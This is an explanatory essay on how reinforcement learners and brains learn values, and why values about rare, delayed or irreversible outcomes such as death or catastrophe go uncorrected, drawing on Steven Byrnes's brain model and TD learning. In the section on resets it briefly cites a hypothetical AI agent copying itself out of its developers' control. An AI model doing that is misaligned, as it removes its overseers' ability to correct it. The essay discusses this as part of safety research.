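# Learned values about rare, delayed or irreversible outcomes that experience never checks

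## How an agent learns values, and how experience corrects them

People wear seat belts, and will swallow foul medicine if a doctor tells them it may save their lives. They did not learn that death is bad by experiencing it, and experience has never tested whether they rate it correctly. Animals and many artificial systems learn what is good and bad largely by acting and then adjusting to the results, a process researchers call reinforcement learning. This adjustment depends on results, but death, rare catastrophes and projects that mature after a career has ended provide few or none. People still hold firm values about all of them.

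Reinforcement learning separates reward, the value function and the world model, which everyday talk of "wanting" does not distinguish. Reward is the signal that trains the agent, such as a sweet taste or a point in a video game. The genome sets it in an animal, and a programmer sets it in a machine. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how good a state, plan or thought is, based on the reward the agent expects to follow from it. A banknote gives no reward itself, but people learn to value it because of what it leads to. The world model is also learned, and it predicts what will happen without rating how good that would be.

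In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a ball to illustrate the difference between updating a world model and updating a value function. Someone who expects the ball to bounce and sees it land dead updates his world model, so he won't expect a bounce next time. If he drops the ball on his foot and it really hurts, the pain updates his value function, and he will afterwards think of dropping it there as a bad idea. Ordinary observation constantly corrects the world model, but correcting a value requires reward. A ground-truth check is an occasion on which reward from outside the value function confirms or corrects an estimate. A cyclist can improve her world model by reading in a newspaper how often lorries kill cyclists, but the newspaper gives her no ground-truth check on how bad her own death would be.

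### The temporal-difference update

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, pick out temporal-difference (TD) learning as the idea most central and novel to the subject. In its simplest form the rule is one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has just reached, and r is the reward it received in between. V(s) and V(s′) are its current estimates of how good those states are. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The term in brackets is the TD error, the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one step. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate.

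Suppose a rat runs along a corridor to a junction, then on to a feeder. It values the corridor at 2 and the junction at 6, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It finds no food at the junction, so r = 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and the corridor's value rises to 2 + 0.1 × 3.4 = 2.34. At the feeder, the rat eats a meal worth 10. The run ends there, so there is no later value to add. The error is 10 − 6 = 4, and the junction's value rises to 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4.

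The corridor gained value before the rat had eaten anything. Its update used the 6, which was itself a guess. Training one value estimate on another instead of on an observed outcome is called bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo method would wait until the end of the run and use the reward the rat collected. Discounted by one step, the meal is worth 9 from the corridor, so the corridor's value would move to 2 + 0.1 × (9 − 2) = 2.7. The textbook's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes the TD method as a combination of Monte Carlo methods and dynamic programming, an older family of planning methods. TD learns from raw experience without a model of the environment, as Monte Carlo methods do, and updates estimates from other estimates without waiting for the final outcome, as dynamic programming does.

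Not having to wait is an advantage. In the 1988 paper that set out the theory, Sutton argued that TD methods converge faster and predict better than conventional ones. He traced the idea back to Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959, which compared its scores for two successive positions and used the difference to revise the earlier score. But an estimate learned this way can be no better than the estimate it is learned from. Suppose an experimenter lifts the rat out at the junction on every run, before it can learn anything more about the junction. The corridor's value still rises, reaching about 5.0 after twenty runs and continuing towards 5.4 (0.9 × 6), whether or not the feeder still has food in it.

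### Dopamine, and the source of the error signal

Psychologists were interested in the rule early because it behaves rather like an animal in a conditioning experiment. Neuroscientists then found something like the bracketed term in the brain. Some neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine fire more when a reward exceeds what the animal expected and less when an expected reward does not come. This signal is usually called reward-prediction error. According to an Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work, the finding helped solidify a useful framework for reinforcement learning at a time when AI researchers still looked to the brain for guidance.

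The idea that dopamine signals prediction error is the best-established neuroscience in this area, though it is still disputed. In some spatial tasks, dopamine ramps up steadily as the animal gets closer to the reward, which looks more like a signal of value than of error. Priestley and Akam (2026) find that interpretation hard to reconcile with evidence from many species and settings that dopamine has the key properties of a prediction error. A rival "causal association" account holds that dopamine helps an animal learn what causes what. A podcast from The Transmitter (2024) with the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri discusses how this differs from the prediction-error account.

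An error signal needs a standard to measure the error against, and a brain has no programmer to supply one. The prediction-error account, even if it is right, does not explain where that standard comes from. Byrnes's model is an attempt to explain it.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes's *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On his account it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only as experience adjusts its connections. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the reactions and drives that the genome specifies, and it sends the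 signals that train the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel and a human can therefore have broadly similar learning algorithms but come to want different things. In Byrnes's deliberately crude example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social standing.

Some of what the Steering Subsystem does involves no learning. The mouse brainstem, for example, seems to contain a detector for expanding dark shapes in the upper field of view, which are often birds of prey, and this detector is connected directly to the circuit for running away. Byrnes thinks such hardwiring makes sense where an animal must get something right from birth, or where a single mistake would be fatal. For most of life the genome has to work through reward instead, but it cannot just reward survival. As Asterisk points out, that signal would come too late, because the animal would be dead before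 it could learn from it. Evolution has supplied intermediate rewards for food and warmth, and also for play and exploration, which benefit the animal only much later.

The genome can wire a fixed detector for an expanding shadow, but it cannot wire anything to the concept of debt or of a sweater, because nobody can predict before birth which neurons in the cortex will represent those concepts. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with learned predictors he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which he places mostly in the striatum and neighbouring structures. Each one takes in activity from across the cortex and learns to predict one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as salivation or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Together they turn any thought, however novel, into a list of scores that innate circuitry can use.

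One Thought Assessor, in effect the value function, predicts valence, which is Byrnes's word for the good-or-bad score that the brain gives to the currently active thought. The Steering Subsystem issues the actual valence, which may differ from the prediction. A thought persists and can control behaviour if its valence is positive, but is replaced by another if its valence is negative.

### The long-term predictor

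A Thought Assessor is built around a short-term predictor, a learned circuit whose output should match a supervisory signal that arrives, say, 0.3 seconds later. To explain foresight over minutes or months, Byrnes adds a loop in which the predictor's own output helps determine the signal that trains it.

His first example is digestion. Food digests faster if the body starts making enzymes before the meal, so a circuit that predicts the meal is useful. This predictor outputs a suggested level of enzyme production. Innate circuitry receives the suggestion and, through what is effectively a two-way switch, sets the level the body actually produces. That level then goes back to the predictor as the correct answer.

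Most of the time the switch is in defer-to-predictor mode. The innate circuitry has no independent evidence about food, so it uses the level the predictor suggests, and the predictor is trained on its own output. While the person's surroundings and thoughts stay the same, the error is zero and no connection changes, however long this lasts and however wrong the suggested level may be.

The innate circuitry overrides the predictor when it has evidence. If there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme, it increases production, whatever the predictor's output. If enzymes have been flowing for a long while and no food has come, it stops production. In both cases, the difference between the override and the predictor's output changes the predictor's connections. After enough meals, the upward and downward corrections average out to zero, and the predictor's output at any moment is its best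 estimate of the next override, even if that override is a long way off.

Some learning happens between overrides. If a person on the way to lunch reads that the restaurant has closed, the predictor's output drops, and the circuit treats the lower output as what the output should have been a moment earlier. This is the same bootstrapping that the TD rule uses, and it has the same weakness, because it helps only if the later guess is better than the earlier one.

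The sweater example applies the circuit to valence. Byrnes is downstairs and cold, and it occurs to him to put on a sweater. He walks upstairs, which takes thirty seconds, and puts it on. The warmth and the feel of the wool trigger innate circuitry, which produces an override with positive valence. While he is walking, his brainstem receives no evidence that anything good is happening. He keeps going because the Steering Subsystem accepts the valence guess, which is positive because similar thoughts came shortly before warmth on earlier occasions.

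The TD rule is reputed to be bad at learning across long delays, because in a simple learner value moves back only one time step per attempt. A month contains nearly nine million intervals of 0.3 seconds, yet people can plan a holiday a month ahead without millions of practice attempts. Byrnes's explanation is that some of the predictor's inputs stay active over time. For example, the idea "I am going to put on my sweater" is active at the bottom of the stairs and still active when the sweater goes on. If the pleasure of putting it on attaches value to that idea, the whole walk upstairs gains value at once, perhaps after a single experience.

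Byrnes's circuit also differs from the textbook in what the value function estimates. In a textbook, value is the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted, which Byrnes calls the summation version. In his switch version, value is the expected next override, whenever it comes. He therefore uses "reward" to mean the ground truth for what the value estimate should be right now, prospects included, rather than one of many amounts the agent adds up.

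In some settings it makes no difference whether an agent predicts its next reward or the sum of its future rewards. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, received a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so its next reward was also the sum. For brains, Byrnes prefers the next-reward version because of how people remember pain. A stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem to him twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty, and five minutes later he could not tell them apart. He grants that a summation model with a more complicated reward function could produce the same result, so the example is suggestive at most. He also argues that long-term planning does not require summation. A person who expects a monster to bite his arm off tomorrow if he eats a jelly bean today will not eat it, because he is thinking about tomorrow and the thought makes the plan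 seem bad.

The difference matters more for uncorrected values than Byrnes's toe example suggests. Suppose a textbook learner with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 stays in one unchanging state that it values at 6 and gets no reward. Each step counts as a reward of zero, so the error is 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6, and the value falls to 5.94 and keeps falling. In the switch circuit, the same period contains no reward signal, not even a zero, so the estimate stays at 6 until an override comes. (A textbook learner without discounting, γ = 1, would also keep its estimate.) So whether a value fades or persists when nothing happens depends on a detail of the algorithm that neuroscience has not settled.

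Byrnes presents this as a toy model. He has run the algorithm in his head but has not simulated it. His diagram has an all-or-nothing switch, but he expects that a real brain blends the guess with its own evidence in varying proportions. Overrides are also less objective than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. Someone alone in bed can think of a joke and laugh, and the pleasure of laughing is an override even though nothing has happened outside his head.

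The general picture has some support. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" but cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect to find them there if the brain has an elaborate innate teacher. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main centre for associative learning. This fits the idea of many predictors, each with its own training signal. Neither finding is direct evidence about the switch, or about whether innate circuitry sends a learned guess back as the correct answer, so those parts remain Byrnes's hypotheses.

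### Continual learning

In Byrnes's model, every override changes a person's predictors, in adulthood as in infancy, and the person acts on the changed values straight away. Learning that continues for as long as a system is in use is called continual learning.

Most of today's AI systems work differently. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a large language model as being trained, then frozen, then evaluated and deployed. After the freeze, the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change, and each conversation starts afresh. Developers train models on human feedback, but in large batches before release. A user's praise during a chat has no effect on the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The article compares the neocortex, which adjusts gradually,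 with the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones, and finds nothing in current language models that does what the hippocampus does.

A frozen system that overrates an outcome will keep overrating it, however often the outcome turns out worse than expected, until its developers notice and train a new version. A continual learner can correct itself the first time reward contradicts its estimate. However, it can also pick up new errors after release, by bootstrapping from poor guesses or from misleading rewards, and an evaluation done before release will not have measured those errors. Byrnes expects human-level AI to eventually learn continually, as brains do, but many AI researchers think a large enough frozen model will not need to.

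## Why rare, delayed and irreversible outcomes escape correction

An agent can learn all its life without finding out that it was wrong about death, or about an accident that most people never have. A rare outcome may never occur in its lifetime, a delayed one may arrive after learning has stopped, and an irreversible one stops the learning. Real outcomes often combine these features, as a nuclear war would, but each feature needs separate treatment because a fix for one can be useless or harmful for another.

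### Rare outcomes

A walker can save time by crossing a railway line instead of going round by the bridge. The time saved is worth 5 to her per crossing, but each crossing also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident worth −100,000. Assume for now that she would survive an accident and go on learning. Accidents subtract an average of 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 per crossing, so the shortcut is worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average, and she should use the bridge.

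The chance that 5,000 crossings pass without an accident is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 per cent. At one crossing a day, they would take nearly fourteen years, and without an accident each one would seem to confirm that the shortcut is worth 5. She would need about 30,000 crossings, or 82 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one accident.

If many such walkers each value the shortcut at the plain average of their own results, then after 5,000 crossings 61 per cent of them will value it at 5. Another 30 per cent will have had one accident and value it at −15, and the remaining 9 per cent will have had more than one and value it at −35 or lower. The average over all the walkers is −5, which is correct, but no walker holds that value and most are too optimistic.

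A fixed learning rate makes the problem worse, because it gives recent results more weight than old ones. Suppose a friend convinces the walker in advance that the shortcut is worth −5, which is correct, but the bridge is closed and she has to cross the line anyway. With α = 0.1, seven crossings without an accident are enough to raise her value above zero. An accident would then lower it by about 10,000, but if she had to keep crossing, 73 uneventful crossings would bring it above zero again. With α = 0.001, her value would stay below zero for about 690 uneventful crossings, still far fewer than the average of 10,000 between accidents.

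More experience corrects this kind of error. If a thousand walkers pooled the rewards from 5,000 crossings each, their data would include about 500 accidents, and their estimate of the average loss would usually fall within half a point of 10. Copies of an AI system that share one value function could pool reward in this way. People mostly pool descriptions of accidents, which improve their world models but give them no ground-truth check.

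### Delayed outcomes

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth only 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, of its immediate value, so even a reward of 100,000 shrinks to about 4. An agent with that discount factor is meant to give distant rewards very little weight, so this is not an error. The difficulty of learning about distant rewards is a separate problem, which remains when γ = 1 and rewards keep their full value at any distance.

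A chain of four states, A, B, C and D, shows the difficulty. The agent always passes through them in that order, and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves D and the episode ends. All four values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and the agent applies the one-step TD rule as it leaves each state. In the first episode, A's value does not change because B's value is still zero when the agent updates A. The values of B and C stay at zero for the same reason, while the reward raises D's value to 0.5. In the second episode, C's value rises to 0.25, but the agent has already updated B by then, so B's value does not change until the third episode.

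| After episode | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

Value moves back one state per episode. In a chain of 1,000 states, the first state keeps its starting value of zero for 999 episodes, and the value it gets in the thousandth is far too small to affect any decision. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, that state takes about 10,000 episodes to get halfway to its correct value.

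*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that the number of updates TD needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the delay. The number grows more slowly in the chain because the learning rate there is fixed. If the rate falls as 1/n, so that each estimate is a plain average of all its past targets, each extra state multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly 2.7. The low learning rate that would help the walker remember rare accidents therefore makes delayed rewards harder to learn.

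Monte Carlo learning doesn't have to pass value back one step at a time, but everything that happens between an action and a distant reward adds noise to the result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe this as a choice between bias in TD and high variance in Monte Carlo, both of which get worse with longer delays. Their remedy is to train a network to predict an episode's total reward from the whole sequence of events, then move the reward to the steps where the prediction changed. A watch repairer who knows the average cost of delivery can count it against the repair without waiting for the parcel to arrive. There are simpler remedies too. An agent that stores the episode and updates its states in reverse order can give A some value after a single run. In Byrnes's model, the idea of the sweater has much the same effect because it stays active from the bottom of the stairs to the top.

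All these methods need the reward to arrive while the agent is still learning. The network in *RUDDER*, for example, learns only from completed episodes. A forester who plants oaks at thirty will die before anyone fells them, so none of his updates will include the timber. His value for forty-year-old oaks can train his value for saplings, but the harvest never trains his value for the forty-year-old oaks. His estimates for younger trees then settle at a discounted version of that uncorrected guess, as the earlier estimates did for the rat that never reached the feeder.

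Extra practice helps with rare accidents, but not with consequences that arrive after an episode ends. If a developer trains an AI system in episodes of 200 steps, and an action has its main consequence at step 1,000, none of the episodes will include that consequence, even if there are a million. More episodes will only make the earlier estimates agree more closely with an estimate that nobody has checked. Training on longer episodes would fix this, and so would training a new version of the system on what happened after the old one's release, but both require waiting for the outcome.

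### Irreversible outcomes

Now suppose the accident on the railway line is fatal. After 5,000 crossings, 61 per cent of the walkers have had no accident, as before, and they all value the shortcut at 5. The other 39 per cent, who learned something from the accident when it was survivable, are now dead.

On a second, busier line, the chance of death is 1 in 1,000 per crossing. After 500 crossings, 61 per cent of the walkers there are still alive. They also value their shortcut at 5, although its true value is 5 − 100 = −95. Survivors of 500 crossings have received exactly the same rewards on either line, so nobody can tell the lines apart by averaging a survivor's past rewards. Someone who had counted the walkers as they set out could do so easily, but would be learning from other people's deaths.

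Some irreversible outcomes leave the learner alive. A family that sells its farm to pay for a bad investment may learn how bad the investment was and value such investments accurately afterwards, but it no longer has a farm to sell. Learning theorists call such a state a trap because the agent can no longer reach good outcomes, whatever it learns, and they have proved results about how traps affect any guarantee that an agent will learn to act well. Whether or not the learner survives, a correct estimate is useful only before the first such outcome, when the agent has no experience to learn it from.

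### When an error lasts

It would be easy to blame bootstrapping for all of this, but a discounted learner does lose its mistakes if it keeps returning to the states in question. Take again the textbook learner that stays in one unchanging state and gets no reward. An estimate V stops changing only when the TD error is zero, which here requires

V = γV

For any γ below 1, the only solution is V = 0. Each visit multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ), so with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the estimate shrinks by a thousandth per visit and halves in about 690 visits. The only solution is also zero for longer loops. If A leads to B and B leads back to A, then V(A) = γV(B) and V(B) = γV(A), so V(A) = γ²V(A), and both must be zero. More generally, mathematicians have proved that simple TD learning converges on the correct values for an agent that behaves in a fixed way, provided that the agent keeps visiting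 every state and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

An error in a state's value can last if the agent never visits that state. A learner that stores its values in a table will keep its initial value for the state. In a neural network, training on other states may shift the value, but this isn't a correction because no reward from the unvisited state contributes to it. The forester does visit the forty-year-old oaks, but his error lasts because he never observes what follows them. He updates other estimates from the value he gives the oaks, while nothing corrects that value.

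An error can also last when there is no discounting. With γ = 1, the equation for the loop becomes V = V, which any number solves. Byrnes's switch circuit likewise keeps its estimate as long as nothing changes and no override comes, so a brain that works this way could hold a mistaken value through years of uneventful experience.

But innate circuitry partly determines whether an experience counts as uneventful. Byrnes borrows an example from the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a schoolboy wanted to join a stage crew but was terrified of heights. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. The fear lasted about fifteen minutes, then suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes's explanation, which he admits is speculative, is that the boy's predictors kept signalling danger at full strength until innate circuitry classed the situation as uneventful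 and forced his body back to normal, and this override corrected the predictors. On this account, if the boy had climbed down after five minutes, there would have been no override to correct them.

A learned value can also decay towards zero when it is correct. Villagers who live below a quiet volcano may have been taught, rightly, a strongly negative value for staying there. In a discounted learner, each year without an eruption still pulls that value towards zero. The absence of reward weakens correct warnings as fast as it weakens superstitions, and meanwhile the learner has had no experience that distinguishes the two.

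### The hot stove effect

An agent chooses much of its own experience, and it bases those choices on the values that need checking. Suppose it takes an option whenever it values that option above zero, and its learning rate is α = 0.1. It values one option at 10 when the true value is −10. Each try lowers the estimate, and after seven tries the estimate is just below zero and the agent stops, having lost 70. It values another option at −10 when the true value is 10. It never tries that option, so the estimate never changes, and over 1,000 opportunities it misses out on 10,000.

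Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards will not sit on a cold one either. They offered the effect as an alternative to the usual explanation of why both organisations and individuals seem to avoid risk and resist change. A learner that repeats what has worked will become biased against risky and novel options, even if it has no dislike of risk or novelty, because those options are the most likely to look worse at first than they are.

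This can happen even if the learner still samples the option occasionally. An animal that prefers one plant will still come across some of the other while it forages. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyzes a case in which payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. It then averages all the samples, weighting them equally.

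If the first two samples average 1, the ten that follow dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single sample that follows dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones affect the final average more. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners finish below zero. More variable payoffs increase this bias, which reaches −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5. With the original payoffs, if learners take no further samples after a bad start, the mean is −0.235.

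Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples, do only somewhat better. Denrell shows that they are right on average across the whole group, but that in the standard case of bell-shaped distributions most of them still end up too pessimistic, while a minority with high estimates balances them out. The pattern was reversed for the railway walkers because the rare result was a disaster, so the majority were too optimistic and a minority were far too pessimistic. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling for long enough. Denrell reports good experimental support for the effect, including evidence that it helps explain why people underestimate how far they can trust others.

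The effect also explains what happens to the walker if she survives an accident. With α = 0.1, one accident lowers her value for the shortcut from 5 to −9,995, about 2,000 times worse than the truth. If the bridge is open, she will use it from then on, so she will never correct the exaggerated value. This does her little harm while the shortcut is a bad choice, but it will harm her if the railway company later builds an underpass and she still avoids it.

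When an outcome is irreversible, an agent can no longer correct an overestimate by taking a small loss. An agent that values a fatal option at 10 will take it once, lose 100,000, and die before it can learn from the loss. An agent that values a harmless option at −100,000 will avoid it and miss a gain of 10 each time, so it would have to miss 10,000 opportunities to lose as much. The surviving agents will therefore include many that are too afraid of something, as well as any that are not afraid enough but have not yet had the chance to act on their mistake.

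The usual remedies for the hot stove effect are dangerous because they also lead learners to try options that really are bad. Denrell and March found that learners take more risks and try more new things if they adapt slowly, make imprecise adjustments or remember unreliably. These learners are less likely to reject a good option after a bad start, but more likely to persist with a bad one. Programmers can produce a similar effect by adding a bonus to options that the agent has not tried recently. If the bonus is the square root of the number of steps since the last try, then an option valued at −50 becomes more attractive than one valued at 0 after 2,500 steps. Given enough time, the agent can correct any finite underestimate, but it is also certain to take a fatal option that it correctly values at −50.

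### Resets and a single life

Game-playing programs avoid this problem when learning about death because the game resets. When the character falls into lava, the episode ends, the program updates its values, and a new episode begins. The death is irreversible within the episode, but the reset returns the game world to an earlier state and keeps the updated values, so the program will face the same choice again with what it has learned.

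Resets in effect make an irreversible outcome reversible, though it is still bad and may still be rare. If the railway line were a simulation and a program crossed it a million times, it would die about a hundred times and could reasonably estimate the expected harm of crossing. It could also explore more safely, since a foolish choice would end only one episode. The hot stove effect would still apply, and a program that died on its first crossing might avoid the line for longer than it should, but its programmer could make it try again.

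Evolution gets its information about death in a comparable way. An animal that dies stops learning, but its population continues, and the genes that made it careless become less common. Over many generations this can produce an innate fear of heights, which then supplies reward to animals that have never fallen. The individual benefits from the deaths of others, but only for dangers that killed its ancestors often enough to change the genome. Motorways and reactors are too recent to have done so.

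Resets help only if the simulation includes the relevant outcome and represents its consequences accurately. A driving simulator in which cars pass harmlessly through pedestrians will teach the wrong value for hitting them. Outside simulation, a reset requires someone who survives the outcome and can act on it. If a robot walks off a cliff, its company can recover the log and retrain its other robots, so the loss need not be irreversible for the fleet. This kind of recovery is impossible if the outcome removes the people who would do the retraining, or their ability to do it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI agent that copies itself out of its developers' control. Reward may still update the agent's values afterwards, but the developers can no longer use the result to fix the problem.

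### The value of a terminal state

Simulating death raises the question of what value the learner should assign to being dead, which real death leaves open. In reinforcement learning, a terminal state, one that ends the episode, conventionally has a value of zero, because value is the sum of future rewards and there are none after the end. Any penalty for dying therefore has to come through the reward on the last step.

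Under this convention, death is exactly as bad as losing the rewards the agent would otherwise have received. An agent that receives 1 on every step with γ = 0.99 has a future worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, so it loses 100 by dying. If the rewards ahead are negative, the agent does better by dying. Programmers often give an agent −1 per step so that it will hurry to the exit of a maze. If the exit is 200 steps away and there is a pit next to the start, then with γ = 1 the exit route is worth −200 and the pit, which ends the episode after one step, is worth −1. The agent will learn to jump into the pit. A penalty of 1,000 for the pit prevents this here, but would not in a maze whose exit is 1,500 steps away.

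A value of zero can also be wrong. Many simulations stop after a fixed number of steps to limit computing time, although nothing in the simulated world has ended. If the programmer treats the cut-off as terminal, the agent learns that nothing follows it, and a future worth 100 appears to be worth only the last reward. A programmer who knows the zero is wrong but cannot run the simulation for longer can instead use the agent's own estimate of the value of the state where it stopped. That estimate may also be wrong, and the earlier values then depend on a guess that no outcome checks, as in the forester's case.

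The convention has no obvious counterpart in Byrnes's switch circuit, because after death there is no next override to predict. The value a person attaches to the thought of her own death stays where her earlier learning and innate reactions have set it, and it may be unrelated to the rewards she would lose by dying.

A programmer can also set a catastrophe's value directly. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent whose state is its distance from a catastrophe that it cannot leave once it enters. On each step the agent chooses a safe action or a gamble, and its reward is the distance it gains or loses. It maximises expected discounted reward, with a discount factor of 0.95, and has no special dislike of risk or loss. Chen fixes the catastrophe's value in advance, at zero or a negative number.

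In one example, the catastrophe is worth −100. The safe action gains 1, while the gamble gains 24 with a probability of 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. Far from the edge, the best policy is to gamble. Within 30 units of the edge, one loss could be fatal, so the best policy is to play safe even though the gamble has the better average. The penalty is only part of the reason, because a catastrophe would also cost the agent its expected future gains, which are worth about 5.1 ÷ 0.05 = 102 far from the edge.

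A much larger penalty does not necessarily make an agent more careful. In another of Chen's examples, the catastrophe carries a penalty of 100,000 and both actions make things worse on average. The safe action always loses 16, while the gamble gains 30 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent gambles in the 16 states closest to the edge because it will eventually reach the catastrophe whatever it does, and each step of delay reduces the discounted penalty by 5 per cent, or 5,000 for a penalty of this size. The gamble was the best action in the states nearest to catastrophe in all 69 declining environments that Chen tested.

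Chen also trained a simple learning agent with no model of the environment, and its values correlated with the calculated ones at 0.98 in the growing case and 1.00 in the declining one. Such an agent can learn that the states near the edge are dangerous only by going over it repeatedly, which is possible in a simulation. Even then, it learns only how to reach or avoid the catastrophe. Chen set the value of the catastrophe itself, and if he had written −100 where −100,000 was right, further training would not have revealed the mistake.

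## The view that untested values rest on associations with past rewards

Chen chose the catastrophe's value and wrote it into the program. Nobody does that for a person, yet most people are sure that a nuclear war would be terrible without having been through one. According to Byrnes, people have learned from reward how bad other experiences are, such as pain, the loss of a friend, or the contempt of someone they admire, and the thought of nuclear war feels bad because it brings those experiences to mind.

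### A score added up from parts

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes treats a thought as a collection of small pieces, each with its own learned valence, and takes the valence of the whole thought to be roughly their weighted sum. If you imagine a teddy bear on your bed, the active concepts might include that particular bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on your bed. As a formula:

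V(thought) ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a measures how strongly one concept is active in the thought, and each w is the weight that concept has acquired from past reward.

Suppose a tired person thinks of getting up to fetch some sweets. "Eating sweets" has a positive weight and "standing up", when she is tired, has a negative one. If the total is positive, she will probably go. Byrnes compares the value function, which has no understanding of any of this, to a big table of good and bad scores that the brain adds up.

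The world model also predicts whether the plan will work, so the value function needs only a positive weight on eating sweets. Suppose the sweets are in a locked cabinet. If she is confident that she can pick the lock, the idea of eating them is strongly active when she thinks about the plan. If she expects to fail, or to need six hours, the idea is only weakly active and the plan appeals to her less.

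A new thought can therefore get a score at once, as long as its parts are familiar. Byrnes traces every weight, often through a long chain, to innate drives, which concern eating when hungry, pain, being liked and probably hundreds of other things. Value spreads by bootstrapping, even between thoughts. If one thought often leads to another, it gains some of the other's value, although nothing has changed in the outside world.

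An idea does not motivate people unless it connects to something they already value. Byrnes imagines telling someone that she must wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd. Neither the rule nor the reason has such a connection, so she will not be persuaded.

### One catastrophe, three scores

The numbers in this example are invented. The second column of the table shows the weight that past reward has given each concept in a woman's mind. She thinks about human extinction in three ways. First she imagines a war in which she and everyone she knows die painfully. Then she reads a sentence giving the probability of extinction. Finally she pictures the world afterwards, with forests growing over the empty cities. The last three columns show how strongly each concept is active in each thought.

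| Concept | Weight | Painful war | Sentence in a report | Forests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical pain | −10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Losing friends | −8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nothing left to be curious about | −4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Quiet woodland | +6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Score of the thought | | −16.0 | −1.7 | +3.6 |

All three thoughts are about the same event, and she may think it equally likely each time. But the first is more than nine times as bad as the second, and the third is mildly pleasant. Nothing in her experience shows which score is closest to the truth.

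Byrnes's example of reframing is a trip to the gym, which feels good when thought of as keeping a New Year's resolution and bad when thought of as going somewhere loud, cold and smelly. If someone switches between these two thoughts within a second or two, Byrnes expects TD learning to bring their values closer together, making the resolution a little less motivating and the noise a little less off-putting. If the woman's thoughts often move from the war to the forests and back, she should likewise come to find the war slightly less terrible and the forests slightly less pleasant, without having learned anything about extinction.

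A linear sum seems to fail for a thought like "the war is about to end". The worse a person finds the war, the more she will like this thought, even though it contains the concept of war. Byrnes replies that "the war ending" can be a separate concept with a positive weight, and that concepts are subtler than his simple model suggests. He does not explain how the brain forms such concepts. He says he doesn't know the details and would not publish them if he did, because they would do more to help people build powerful AI than to make it safe.

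If any combination of ideas can count as a new concept with its own weight, the model can fit almost any pattern of values, and it predicts little until someone can establish independently which concepts a person has. Allowing such concepts also weakens the explanation of untested values, because the positive weight of "the war ending" cannot come from adding the weights of "war" and "ending" and so needs its own past association with reward.

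A strongly negative score for an outcome may not lead someone to prevent it. In Byrnes's model, the brain tends to drop thoughts with negative valence, so someone who finds a catastrophe unbearable may stop thinking about it. He accepts that there is a lot of truth in this objection, but replies that people can often switch to the positive version of the same aim. For example, someone who can't bear to think about her enemies winning the war can still enjoy planning their defeat.

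### The cocaine example

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. His world model makes the right prediction, but his value function does not reflect it. He explains the gap by credit assignment, the process that raises or lowers the value of concepts when reward arrives. Credit assignment responds strongly to intense feelings experienced firsthand, but only weakly to hearsay or to neuroscience papers about how the drug binds to dopamine transporters. He points out that people get addicted to cocaine after using it, not after reading about it.

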